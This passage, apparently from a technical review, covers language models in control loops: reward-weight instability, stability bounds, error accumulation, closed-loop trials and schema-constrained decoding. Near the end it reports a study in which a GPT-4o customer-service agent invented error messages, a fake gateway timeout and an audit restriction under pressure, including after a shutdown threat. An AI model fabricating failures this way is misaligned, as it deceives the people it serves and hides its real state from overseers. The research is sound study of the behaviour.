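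The throttling result is also hard to interpret. A limit on changes keeps the old weights in use after the traffic has changed, and a gradual transition spreads each change over many steps. Either effect could have offset the benefit of fewer changes.

Other experiments also indicate that a single well-timed change of reward need not ruin training. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet. One planned switch, from a reward for partial progress to a reward closer to the real task, gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 when the later reward was used from the start. People designed both rewards, and results varied widely across the eight seeds.

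Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a fresh one at the switch. If an outdated critic were the only problem, this should help fairly consistently. Replacing the critic lowered final success from 0.120 to 0.087 when the switch came at epoch 50, but raised it from 0.015 to 0.142 at epoch 500. A fresh critic starts out inaccurate, and there may have been less to gain from discarding the old one at epoch 50 because it had adapted less to the first reward.

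Changing the weights between training runs avoids the problem. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model revise the weights for a racing game after each full run. The share of successful laps rose from 12.4% with the first weights to 80.4% after five revisions. A capable language model can evidently choose useful weights when it sees the results and the agent has time to learn from each set. However, each revision requires a complete training run, which may be impractical for a satellite with changing traffic.

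### Where the jumps come from

Li attributes the jumps to sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, the pieces of text it writes one at a time, and picks one at random. The temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely token. Li used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power. If the next digit is a 5 with 60% probability and a 0 with 40%, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, and the model writes the 0 less than 2% of the time. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, it still writes the 0 about 40% of the time.

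Sampling could therefore produce frequent jumps between 0.005 and 0.5 only if the model gave 0 and 5 nearly equal probability as the first digit after the decimal point. Otherwise the jumps must have come from differences in the prompts. Li says that the language model's outputs varied three to five times as much as the small network's for the same measurements, but the small network is deterministic and should not vary at all for identical input. The comparison probably includes calls with different measurements, so some of the variation may be a response to real changes in traffic. Repeated calls with one unchanged prompt would show how much of the variation was true inconsistency.

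The usual training method may make large jumps more likely. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) points out that the standard training loss ignores how close two numbers are. If the correct weight is 0.50, an answer of 0.49 has two wrong digits and 0.00 has only one, although 0.49 is far closer. Fine-tuning on 1,980 examples might not have been enough to teach Qwen3-4B which numbers are close. The small network had 11 times as many samples and a much simpler task, so its advantage is weak evidence of how larger language models would perform.

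### Remedies

Li tried to steady the language model by retrieving past weights with known performance. The database held 47 cases from the earlier tests, each with traffic measurements, weights and the data rate they achieved. The software scored each case by

score = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × p / p_max

where d is the distance between the old and current measurements, σ is 0.5, p is the data rate in that case and p_max is the best rate in the database. A case with identical measurements but half the best rate scores 0.5. One at a distance of 0.5 with the best rate scores about 0.61, so it ranks higher. The best cases then go into the prompt as examples.

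Li made five calls per traffic pattern. In the polar handover, retrieval moved the switching weight from 0.800 to an average of 0.952, close to the supposed best value of 0.96. In the busy-and-quiet pattern, it halved the coefficient of variation across the weights, from 0.066 to 0.033. Retrieval made almost no difference in the burst pattern.

Li did not test the effect on a full training run. Even without retrieval, the variation was far below the 0.87 in the satellite logs, so the test did not reproduce the jumps that retrieval was supposed to prevent. It is unclear whether moving toward 0.96 is an improvement, because the network that followed such weights did badly.

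Li's preferred design uses the language model only to translate an operator's commands into objectives, and the small network sets the weights. In a test with four successive commands, this design scored 0.52 for satisfying the operator's intent, compared with 0.57 for keyword rules and 0.53 for a version that ignored the commands. Li still sees value in the language model because it distinguished between commands that the rules confused, but the scores provide no evidence of better control.

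Li does not report trying deterministic decoding, an obvious remedy in which the model always picks the most likely token. This removes random sampling but may not make the answers fully repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models' answers can still vary at temperature zero. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), one cause is that computers add numbers in a different order when they process several requests together. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can reverse the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Li's model also used 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that quantization amplifies a related effect even when requests run alone.

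Even with repeatable decoding, similar traffic might not get similar weights, because a small change in the prompt could still change the weight from 0.5 to 0.005. Averaging several answers would reduce the jumps, but the average of those two weights is about 0.25, which the model never output. Li reports no test of averaging either.

Another approach is to build a critic that still works when the weights change. The value in the satellite formula is the weighted sum of five predictions, one each for data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness. An ordinary critic learns only the total, but one that learned the five parts separately would let software recalculate the total as soon as a weight changed. Abels, Roijers and colleagues built a value network of this kind in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also takes the weights as an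 input. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to PPO and gives the weights to the actor as well.

The critic needs the weights as an input even though it predicts unweighted quantities. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights affect what the agent does and therefore what it will encounter. Raising the outage weight should reduce outages as the policy adapts, which makes the old outage prediction wrong. Li lists demand, channel conditions and queue lengths as the satellite agent's inputs. Without information about the current weights, the agent could learn of a change only through its rewards.

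## From a wrong decision to a wrong movement of the plant

When a language model writes or adjusts a reward, its mistakes affect the plant only after a policy has been trained on that reward. When it supervises a running controller or picks actions itself, a mistake can move a valve within seconds. How far the plant then deviates depends mostly on which number is wrong and how long it stays in effect.

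### A bounded error in a stable loop

Du and Chan model such a system as two loops running at different speeds. In the fast loop, a conventional controller computes a command u from the plant's state x, often many times a second. In the slow loop, the language model supplies the controller's parameters θ, such as a setpoint, a limit or a tuning value. The controller keeps using the same θ until the next successful call. Each answer has the form

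θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal setting at that moment and δ is the language model's error. If the right setpoint is 21 °C and the model returns 31, then δ is 10. Nobody knows δ in advance, so Du and Chan bound it only in probability: the chance that it exceeds a given size is at most some known value. That chance may fall slowly as the size grows, in which case very large errors are uncommon but not negligible.

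The next step is to convert an error in θ into an error in the command. A control law is Lipschitz in θ if changing θ never changes the command by more than a fixed multiple L of that change. In that case

error in the command ≤ L × size of δ

The last step concerns the plant's response. A loop is input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting point fades and a disturbance of limited size can push it only a limited distance. The standard inequality is

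‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖d‖ so far)

Here x is the distance from the intended operating point and d is the disturbance, in this case the error in the command. The first term shrinks to zero over time. The second grows with the largest disturbance and is zero if there is none.

Together, these steps imply that a bounded error in θ causes a bounded error in the command, which causes a bounded deviation of the plant. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because anyone who applies it has to justify the assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of calls for their own application. Some of those assumptions are doubtful for language models. Du and Chan point out that these models lack the boundedness and continuity that analyses of learned controllers usually rely on. The template also fits poorly when the model chooses between operating modes, such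 as heating and cooling, because choosing the wrong mode is not a small error. Stability under such switches remains largely unanalysed.

### A wrong setpoint and a wrong gain

A very simple room shows where the template works and where it fails. Let x be the temperature, k the number of the time step, r the setpoint and K the gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k), with u(k) = −K(x(k) − r)

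Substituting the second equation into the first gives the gap between temperature and setpoint at the next step:

x(k+1) − r = (1 − 0.1K) × (x(k) − r)

With a gain of 4, the gap between the room temperature and the setpoint shrinks to 0.6 of its size at every step. A room at 19 °C with a setpoint of 21 °C warms to 19.8 °C, then 20.28 °C, and continues towards 21 °C.

If the language model returns a setpoint of 31 instead, the resting point rises by the full 10-degree error. Starting from 21, the room is 4 degrees too warm after one step and 9.2 degrees too warm after five. If the next call returns 21, the room cools back at the same rate.

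This result follows from the template. With a gain of 4, a 10-degree setpoint error changes the command by 40. If that command error stays constant, it adds 4 degrees at each step, while the existing deviation is multiplied by 0.6. The total deviation therefore cannot exceed 4 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 10 degrees.

Now suppose the setpoint is right but the model misplaces a decimal point and returns a gain of 40. The factor becomes 1 − 4 = −3, so each step reverses the gap and triples it. The temperature goes from 19 to 27, then to 3, then to 75. A real heater has a maximum output, so the temperature would not reach such extremes, but it would keep swinging back and forth.

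The gap shrinks only if 1 − 0.1K is between −1 and 1, so K must be between 0 and 20. Within that range, even a large error may do no harm. With a gain of 12 instead of the correct 4, the room settles faster, after a slight overshoot. A gain of −1 is a smaller error, but it makes the gap grow by 10% at every step.

The template fails for the gain of 40 even though the error in the gain is bounded at 36. The gain multiplies the gap, so the command is wrong by 36 times the gap. This command error grows as the room diverges, so no fixed L covers it. A bounded error guarantees a bounded deviation only if every value it can produce stays within the stabilising range. Even within that range, the room can still settle at an intolerable 31 °C.

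### How rare errors add up

A supervisor that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 76%. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about 7 in a million. At the original error rate, deciding only every 15 minutes lowers the chance to about 9% a day and 49% a week, although each bad setting then stays in force 15 times as long.

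Errors are unlikely to be independent across calls, because similar prompts tend to produce similar errors. If bad calls came in runs of ten, at the same overall rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one run in a day would be only about 13%, but the plant would have to withstand ten bad settings in a row. In the example room, with one step per minute, a single bad setpoint moves the temperature by 40% of the error before the next call corrects it. Ten in a row move it by more than 99% of the error.

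Errors may also be more common when conditions are difficult. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a traffic-signal system that consults a language model when conditions look complex or abnormal. The system consulted the model 18.6% of the time under balanced demand and 46.9% of the time during sudden surges. The share of the model's explanations that didn't match the traffic or the final signal rose from 6.5% to 10.4%. Multiplying the two rates gives mismatched explanations in about 1.2% of decisions in balanced traffic and 4.9% in surges. A mismatched explanation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, but an error rate measured in ordinary traffic would probably underestimate the rate during a surge.

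### When feedback corrects an error and when it reinforces it

Feedback can expose a bad decision by measuring its result. In a simulated power grid described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent disconnected a line as instructed and recalculated the power flow, which revealed excessive voltage at two points in the network. It then lowered the generators' setpoints, reran the calculation and found no remaining violations.

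This works only if the model interprets the feedback correctly. In *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026), language models build road-traffic simulations and repair the ones that fail. One repair attempt raised the success rate on harder tasks from 30% to 50%. On simple tasks it lowered the rate from 90% to 80%, because the reviewing model sometimes mistook harmless warnings for failures. These models did not control a plant, but a supervisor that misreads an alarm could similarly change a good setting to a worse one.

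Feedback can also hide an error. Suppose a heating supervisor wrongly concludes that a meeting room is empty, lowers the setpoint and records "room unoccupied" in its notes. The room cools to the new setpoint, so the temperature reading looks normal. The next call includes the note as fact, and the supervisor keeps the heating low. Only separate evidence, such as an occupancy sensor or a complaint, could contradict the note, and the supervisor might discount it.

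Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model playing a Pokémon video game. False information about the game entered the model's goals and summaries, where it could take a very long time to undo. This "context poisoning", as the report calls it, sometimes led the model to ignore common sense and repeat the same false statement. It could also lead to odd strategies, such as deliberately letting the whole team faint.

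A model may also make more mistakes simply because its earlier mistakes are in the prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped considerably, but this only suits tasks that don't depend on older information. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason at length before answering.

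This creates a dilemma for control, where long reasoning adds delay and recent history is often useful. ThermoLLM, for example, ran with reasoning switched off and included the last ten steps, or two and a half hours, in every prompt. Its energy use was nearly identical across repeated runs, so there is no sign that errors built up. A controller with a longer memory or a less predictable plant might be more vulnerable to such a buildup.

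### Late, failed and wrong answers

Du and Chan distinguish three faults that can look alike from the plant's side.

**A delay** means the answer was right for an earlier state of the plant. If the language model only supplies a setpoint, the fast controller keeps the loop stable until the next setpoint arrives. If the model computes the command itself, the delay can make a good rule unstable. In the example room, a gain of 15 normally halves the gap at every step. If the reading is one step old, the safe range for the gain shrinks from 0–20 to 0–10. With a gain of 15, a room that starts 2 degrees too cold then becomes 4 degrees too warm and later more than 7 degrees too cold.

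Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* that answering a batch of about three traffic-signal requests took 9.09 seconds on average. Their longest green phase was 40 seconds, so queues could change noticeably before an answer arrived. A simulator that pauses while the model computes would not show this effect.

**A failed call** produces no answer. Du and Chan treat it like a lost message in a network, so the controller keeps the last θ. Software can detect the failure easily, and the old setting is usually safe for a while. Failed calls may be rare. Bhatt and colleagues recorded none in seven week-long runs of each of their two language-model controllers, so every fallback to fixed rules came from an invalid output.

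**A wrong answer** arrives on time and in the right format, and the controller uses it. Du and Chan compare it to a corrupted measurement that the receiver accepts. Statistics on failed calls or response times don't reveal the wrong answer.

A failed call can also lead to a wrong answer. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had GPT-4o set the heater and fan of a physical greenhouse about half a metre wide. In one case the target was 31.0 °C, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and the surrounding air was at 22.6 °C. GPT-4o was supposed to consult records of an earlier run under a conventional controller. Its first database query returned the run's start and end times, but the second, which should have fetched the temperatures and commands, failed. GPT-4o still set the heater to 75% and turned the fan on, citing "historical data".

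That command would probably have cooled the greenhouse when it needed to warm up. The 100-watt heater would have supplied 75 watts, while the fan, at its rated airflow, would have removed roughly 130 watts by replacing warm air with air almost six degrees cooler. If the software had treated the failed query as a failed call, it could have kept the previous setting.

### Closed-loop trials

Most trials with language models as decision-makers report results such as energy use or travel time, and few count individual wrong decisions.

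Despite the failed query, all of Rasheed and colleagues' greenhouse controllers followed the target temperature reasonably well when they could use the fan freely. Access to past data or a prediction model changed how they used the heater and fan more than it improved accuracy. When the prompt asked for minimal fan use, the controllers with prediction models followed falling targets less closely, because the fan was the main source of cooling.

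Even a run that the paper presents as a success contains an error. GPT-4o used a prediction model to compare four heater settings for a target of 30 °C. The predictions were 30.08 °C at full power and 28.93 °C at 80% power, yet in the published log GPT-4o named 80% as the closest, with the explanation that full power could overshoot. Feedback handles this kind of error well, since the next reading would show that the greenhouse was still too cold.

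*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that chose temperature setpoints in a working office, using sensor readings, past data and comments from the occupants. Compared with normal operation, energy use fell by up to 47.92% and comfort improved by up to 26.36%. These are best cases, but they show that the approach can work outside a simulator. Asking the model to justify its choices with data also made its predictions steadier.

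Lower energy use can come at the expense of air quality. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, had GPT-5 control a simulated four-zone ventilation system. Every five minutes it set seven devices: four zone dampers, an outdoor-air damper, a chilled-water valve and a fan. Over five summer days, GPT-5 used 6.8–7.4% less electricity than a controller based on standard industry rules, but it let in less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within limits less often. A conventional reinforcement-learning controller saved only 4.5% but did better than the rule-based controller on both temperature and carbon dioxide.

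GPT-5 might have misjudged the effect of the dampers, or it might have given energy savings too much weight. Shioda and colleagues tested the first possibility by asking models how a change in one device would affect the building five minutes later. GPT-5 got three of four cases right. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was unreliable, and 200 steps of reinforcement learning on exact simulation results did not help. The training could only reinforce good actions that the model already proposed, and a model that can't predict a damper's effect will propose few.

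ThermoLLM shows a similar trade-off in summer. Bhatt and colleagues ranked it first for energy and comfort combined in all six of their scenarios, but in the three June scenarios the share of uncomfortable readings was 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points higher than under fixed rules. In January it did far better than the rules. In Chicago, for example, it reduced that share from 62% to 5%.

**Traffic.** A language model that consistently chooses badly can do worse than chance. Guo and colleagues compared many controllers on five simulated scenarios from Jinan and Hangzhou in China. The average trip took 810 to 1,300 seconds when the small model Hunyuan-Lite chose the signals, and 524 to 606 seconds when the signals were chosen at random. In one Jinan scenario, the average wait at intersections was 950 seconds with Hunyuan-Lite and 97 seconds with random signals. This is likely because random choices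 eventually give every direction a green light, while a model that keeps choosing the same directions can leave one queue waiting indefinitely.

Their own system, HeraldLight, uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose both the signal phase and its length. It had the shortest average trips in all five scenarios. But cars waited longer at intersections than under DynamicLight, a conventional learned controller. In one Hangzhou scenario, the average wait was 120 seconds, compared with 54 under DynamicLight.

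**Power grids.** Du and Chan warn that one hallucinating agent can spread errors through a group of connected agents before anyone notices. Neubauer and colleagues add that studies of chained model calls rarely measure how errors propagate. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) measured this in a simulated rural grid with a chain of three learned programs. The first forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates voltages, and the third, a very small language model, decides every 15 minutes how much power to store and how much renewable generation to cut.

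An output counted as a hallucination if it missed the true value by more than a set tolerance, caused an avoidable voltage violation or contradicted the model's stated expectations. When no faults were deliberately introduced, the language model hallucinated in 0.38% of steps over 52 test days, or about 19 times. Nearly all of these hallucinations misstated how much generation the model's action would cut. Only one of its proposed actions would have been unsafe.

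Bahi and Masrur then inserted faults and simulated the grid's response. Of 257 episodes with faults in the forecasts or voltage estimates, only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from faults in the language model's own output, which no later stage could absorb. In the worst case, a unit error in that output raised the voltage at seven points to as much as 6.7% above nominal, when the limit was 5%. All the measurements were correct, and none of the programs reported a problem.

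The three-in-257 figure may not hold for other systems, because the inserted faults were synthetic and the language model had only 0.83 million parameters and a narrow task. Bahi and Masrur caution that a large language model may fail differently. For instance, one that reads free text and keeps notes between calls could record a false conclusion from a single bad forecast and keep using it in later calls.

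## Restricting the form of the output

Engineers can prevent some errors while the language model is still writing. Most commands to a controller have a fixed form, such as a mode from a short list followed by a number, so software can prevent the model from writing anything else. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes guarantees about an output's structure from guarantees that it is true or fits its context. Restricting the output guarantees only its structure. Worked examples in the prompt, retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning make errors less likely but provide neither kind of guarantee.

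### How software blocks a token

A schema is a machine-readable description of a valid output. Engineers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. Schema-constrained generation enforces the schema on every token. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the basic loop, which works roughly like this:

1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every valid text and no invalid one.
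2. It finds where the text written so far stands in the grammar.
3. It works out which tokens could come next and still leave a valid ending possible.
4. The model assigns a probability to every token, as usual. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. The decoder picks a token, and the process repeats from step 2 until the output is complete.

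Step 3 is difficult because tokens do not correspond one-to-one with the grammar's symbols. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up this step by computing in advance which combinations of tokens and symbols can occur.

The alternative is to let the model finish, check the result and ask again if it is invalid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this rejection sampling. It works with any model, but a model that produces valid text one time in eight needs eight attempts on average. Software can also reject an invalid answer without asking again, as ThermoLLM does when it replaces an out-of-range setpoint with a rule-based one.

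### A thermostat command

Suppose the schema for a thermostat command has four required fields:

- **reason:** any text
- **sensor:** room_301_temp or room_302_temp
- **mode:** heat, cool or off
- **setpoint:** a whole number from 16 to 25

When the model chooses the thermostat's mode, it might give "heat" a probability of 50%, "cool" 20% and "eco" 30%, although this thermostat has no eco mode. The software sets "eco" to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.7, which gives 71% and 29%. This keeps invented modes from reaching the thermostat, and the same restriction keeps out invented sensors. But the model now chooses "heat" or "cool" when it would have written "eco". A check after generation would have rejected "eco" and could have kept the last valid setting.

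Restricting the output can also hide a mistake in a number. Suppose the format only allows numbers that start with 1 or 2, and the model is about to write 31. The software blocks the 3, so the model may write 21 or 25 instead, and no one can tell from the command that it made a mistake. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model tries to write 89,000, but the format forbids the comma and the model writes 890000, which is ten times too large.

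The schema accepts a wrong temperature if it is within the range. It also accepts a command with a false reason, such as one that sets room 301 to 17 °C because the room is "empty" when it is full. If the same readings lead to 17 °C in one call and 24 °C in the next, both commands are valid, just as the satellite's fluctuating reward weights were. The schema therefore removes invented interface elements and some wrong values, but it doesn't remove the other two kinds of error, false beliefs and inconsistency.

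### Which schemas the software can enforce

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding engines on most of them. The table shows how often a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, produced valid output without an engine and with three of the engines.

| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
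| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 59% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% |

A thermostat command is closest to the first row, where the model did well even without help. Outlines did worse than the unaided model on larger schemas, mainly because it ran out of time. It could take from 40 seconds to ten minutes to process some schema features, including lists of permitted values. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but its output was valid for all the ones it accepted. These engines have probably improved since early 2025.

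An engine that accepts a schema may still fail to enforce part of it. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid outputs in 38 categories and Guidance in one. If an engine ignored the upper limit on the setpoint, a command for 31 °C would pass without warning. Engineers can guard against this by also checking the finished output with an ordinary schema validator.

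Generation speed also depends on the engine. Guidance needed 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the unrestricted model and 30 to 47 for Outlines. Guidance is faster because it can skip the model where the grammar leaves only one continuation. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower than plain prompting on school mathematics. Such delays hardly matter to a supervisor that decides every 15 minutes, but they could rule out a decision-maker that must respond within seconds.

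### Valid answers that are wrong

An output in the right format often contains wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and only 46.9% of its answers were correct throughout. The best models got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the expected value was "American", so some of these errors would be harmless in practice.

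Researchers disagree about whether restricting the form of the output makes answers worse. Geng and colleagues found that it slightly improved results on three reasoning tasks. For example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.8% of school mathematics problems with Guidance, up from 80.1% without it.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found the opposite in models with fewer than three billion parameters. Enforcing a schema that left room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In another test, a small Qwen model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt only asked for JSON and 48.0% when software enforced the schema. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry lasting 180 minutes.

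The calendar result is puzzling because every output was already valid without enforcement. If the prompt had asked for the same layout that the software permitted, there would have been almost nothing to block. The software may have imposed a different field order or different spacing, which can change what a small model writes next. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong, so the model had evidently interpreted the rest of the request correctly.

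Asking for a particular format can reduce accuracy more than enforcing it does. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately in six open-weight models. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting the open-weight models answer freely first and convert the answer in a second call improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two.

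Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely if the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. The probability of the right answer becomes

P(right answer with blocking) = P(right answer without blocking) / Z

where Z is the product of the shares of probability that remain after blocking at each step towards that answer. Z is at most 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. In the thermostat example, Z for the mode is 0.7. The proof requires the schema to permit the right answer; if it doesn't, the probability falls to zero.

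In tests of eleven open-weight models, enforcement maintained or improved accuracy under these conditions. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limiting the permitted values, such as to exactly four letters. However, the tasks were narrow, and most of this evidence comes from a task of joining the last letters of a list of names.

Blocking invalid outputs makes wrong but valid answers more likely, as well as right ones. In Ray's main experiment, wrong but valid outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Suppose a model in a control loop gives commands that are right 70% of the time, wrong but valid 10% of the time and invalid 20% of the time. If blocking divides the invalid share between the other two in proportion to their size, 87.5% of commands are right and 12.5% are wrong. A controller that used to keep its last setting after every invalid command would then act on wrong commands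 a quarter more often. Asking again until the output is valid has the same effect. Whether either method is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong command does compared with an old setting.

### How blocking distorts the probabilities

The redistribution is often not proportional, because the software checks only whether a valid ending is possible, not how likely the model was to write one. Suppose each digit of the setpoint is a separate token. The model starts with 2 60% of the time and with 1 otherwise. After a 1, it always writes 9. After a 2, it writes 8 90% of the time and 1 otherwise. Without any restriction, the setpoint is 28 in 54% of cases, 19 in 40% and 21 in 6%.

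If a model answers 19 in 40% of cases, 21 in 6% and 28 in 54%, only 28 is outside the permitted range. When software discards 28 and asks again, 19 makes up 87% of the accepted answers and 21 makes up 13%. When software blocks tokens instead, the model still starts with 2 in 60% of cases, because both first digits are allowed. The software then blocks the 8, which leaves only 21, so 21 becomes the most common answer at 60%.

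*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that when invalid tokens are blocked at each step, the outputs follow a different distribution from the model's own distribution over valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If the model considers every string equally likely, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. Blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all outputs start with 0 and must then continue with zeros.

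The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a valid output. In the setpoint example, that chance is 0.1 after a 2 and 1 after a 1, so the weights become 0.06 and 0.40, the same as with rejection sampling. Calculating this chance exactly is usually impractical, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it from 1,000 unrestricted outputs per grammar. On code and database grammars, their main versions reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five on average and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain blocking.

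*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model to work within the grammar, which improved results by 9.8 points on average when the decoder always picked the most likely permitted token. Lee and colleagues measured a small drop under enforcement, which suggests that distortion does limited harm to average accuracy. Distortion matters more if software treats an answer's frequency as a sign of the model's confidence.

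### Required fields that force an invention

A schema can also cause hallucination. Suppose a thermostat command must state whether the room is occupied, and the schema permits only "yes" or "no". If the occupancy sensor is offline, the model can't answer "unknown". It has to guess, and the next program receives the guess in the same format as a measurement.

Lee and colleagues saw a related failure when they enforced an XML format on GPT-5.4-nano. The model filled the required answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points.

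Conflicting instructions can have a similar effect without any schema. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) investigated this in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* after a deployment test in which a user threatened a GPT-4o banking agent with disconnection and it produced three fake Python error messages. When the user later offered the one-time password the agent had asked for, it carried on normally.

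In the experiments that followed, software prevented a GPT-4o agent from doing what a customer wanted, such as looking up a bill. A second language model played the increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels of pressure, numbered 0 to 8, the agent had fewer and fewer honest ways to respond. At level 5, for example, it had no billing data and was not allowed to step out of its role. At level 7, it could not retract earlier claims either.

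Rodríguez and colleagues counted no fabrications in 420 turns at levels 0 to 4, but they also mention an invented audit restriction at level 4. They then ran four 60-turn sessions at level 5 and four at level 7. Six of the eight sessions contained fabrications, which appeared in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. In one case, the agent's simulated screen showed a cut-off message beginning "ERROR 50". The agent completed it as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" and told the customer that the billing system had timed out.

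The fabrications were partly prompted. Earlier levels had allowed "plausible explanations" and hinted at this strategy, and level 7 added examples. The study covered one older model in customer service, not physical control, and did not test constrained decoding. Rodríguez and colleagues only hypothesise that a schema might move an invention from a restricted field into the free-text explanation, which in the thermostat command would be the reason field.

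While the agent had options that let it avoid making up an answer, it did use them, which supports adding one to every schema. The occupancy field could accept "unknown", and the mode field could accept "no change", which would tell the controller to keep its last valid setting. Models will not always use these options, just as those tested on HomeBench often failed to return the error marker.

### Checking names, units and combinations

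A fixed schema lists only the sensors that existed when an engineer wrote it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the list as the model writes, using the names that exist at that moment. In one test, a model that could write any column name in a database query invented a name in every one of 90 queries, which is impossible when it is restricted to real names. Across the paper's database tests, the share of queries with the correct result rose from 76% to 100%, but the system generated text 10.6 to 17.8% more slowly than with XGrammar.

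More capable models still benefit from a list of allowed names. Without restrictions, a leading model used a name from a closely related programming language in every sample. A building controller could apply the same method by rebuilding its list of sensors before each call to leave out any that are offline, though the model could still choose the wrong sensor.

Software can also check names after the model generates them. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes a financial assistant that calls about 20 software tools. The prompt lists every tool, and the software checks each call against a register before running it. If the tool's name is not in the register, the model receives an error message listing the valid names and can try again. About 5% of the initial training examples demonstrate this recovery. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% after the initial training to under 1% after reinforcement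 learning, which penalised invented names. Liu does not separate the effects of the checks and the training, so the register may account for only part of the improvement.

Most of the remaining failures involved real tools. In a sample of 200 failures, 39% had a wrong parameter value, 26% left out a necessary call and 9% contained an invented name. Many of the wrong values were badly formatted identifiers or dates. A stricter schema could catch some of those, but not a wrong date in the correct format.

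Units need a separate check because a JSON number has none. A Celsius range of 16 to 25 would catch a room temperature given in Fahrenheit, such as 70, but it would not help with a command to raise the temperature by 2 degrees, because 2 is a valid number on either scale. A field name such as "setpoint_celsius" makes the expected unit clear to the model. A separate unit field lets software do the conversion, but the model can still put the wrong unit in it. In the GridAnchor experiment, a single unit error raised voltages.

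**Rules that link fields** often cannot be expressed in a fixed schema. If the engine supports conditions, a schema can forbid a setpoint when the mode is "off". But standard JSON Schema cannot compare two numbers in the same output, so it cannot require the heating setpoint to be at least one degree below the cooling setpoint. ThermoLLM partly avoids this problem by using ranges that meet at 23.25 °C, so the heating target can equal the cooling target but never exceed it. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce the one-degree gap after generation and also reject a setpoint that is too far from the previous one.

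## Comparing several answers and abstaining when they disagree

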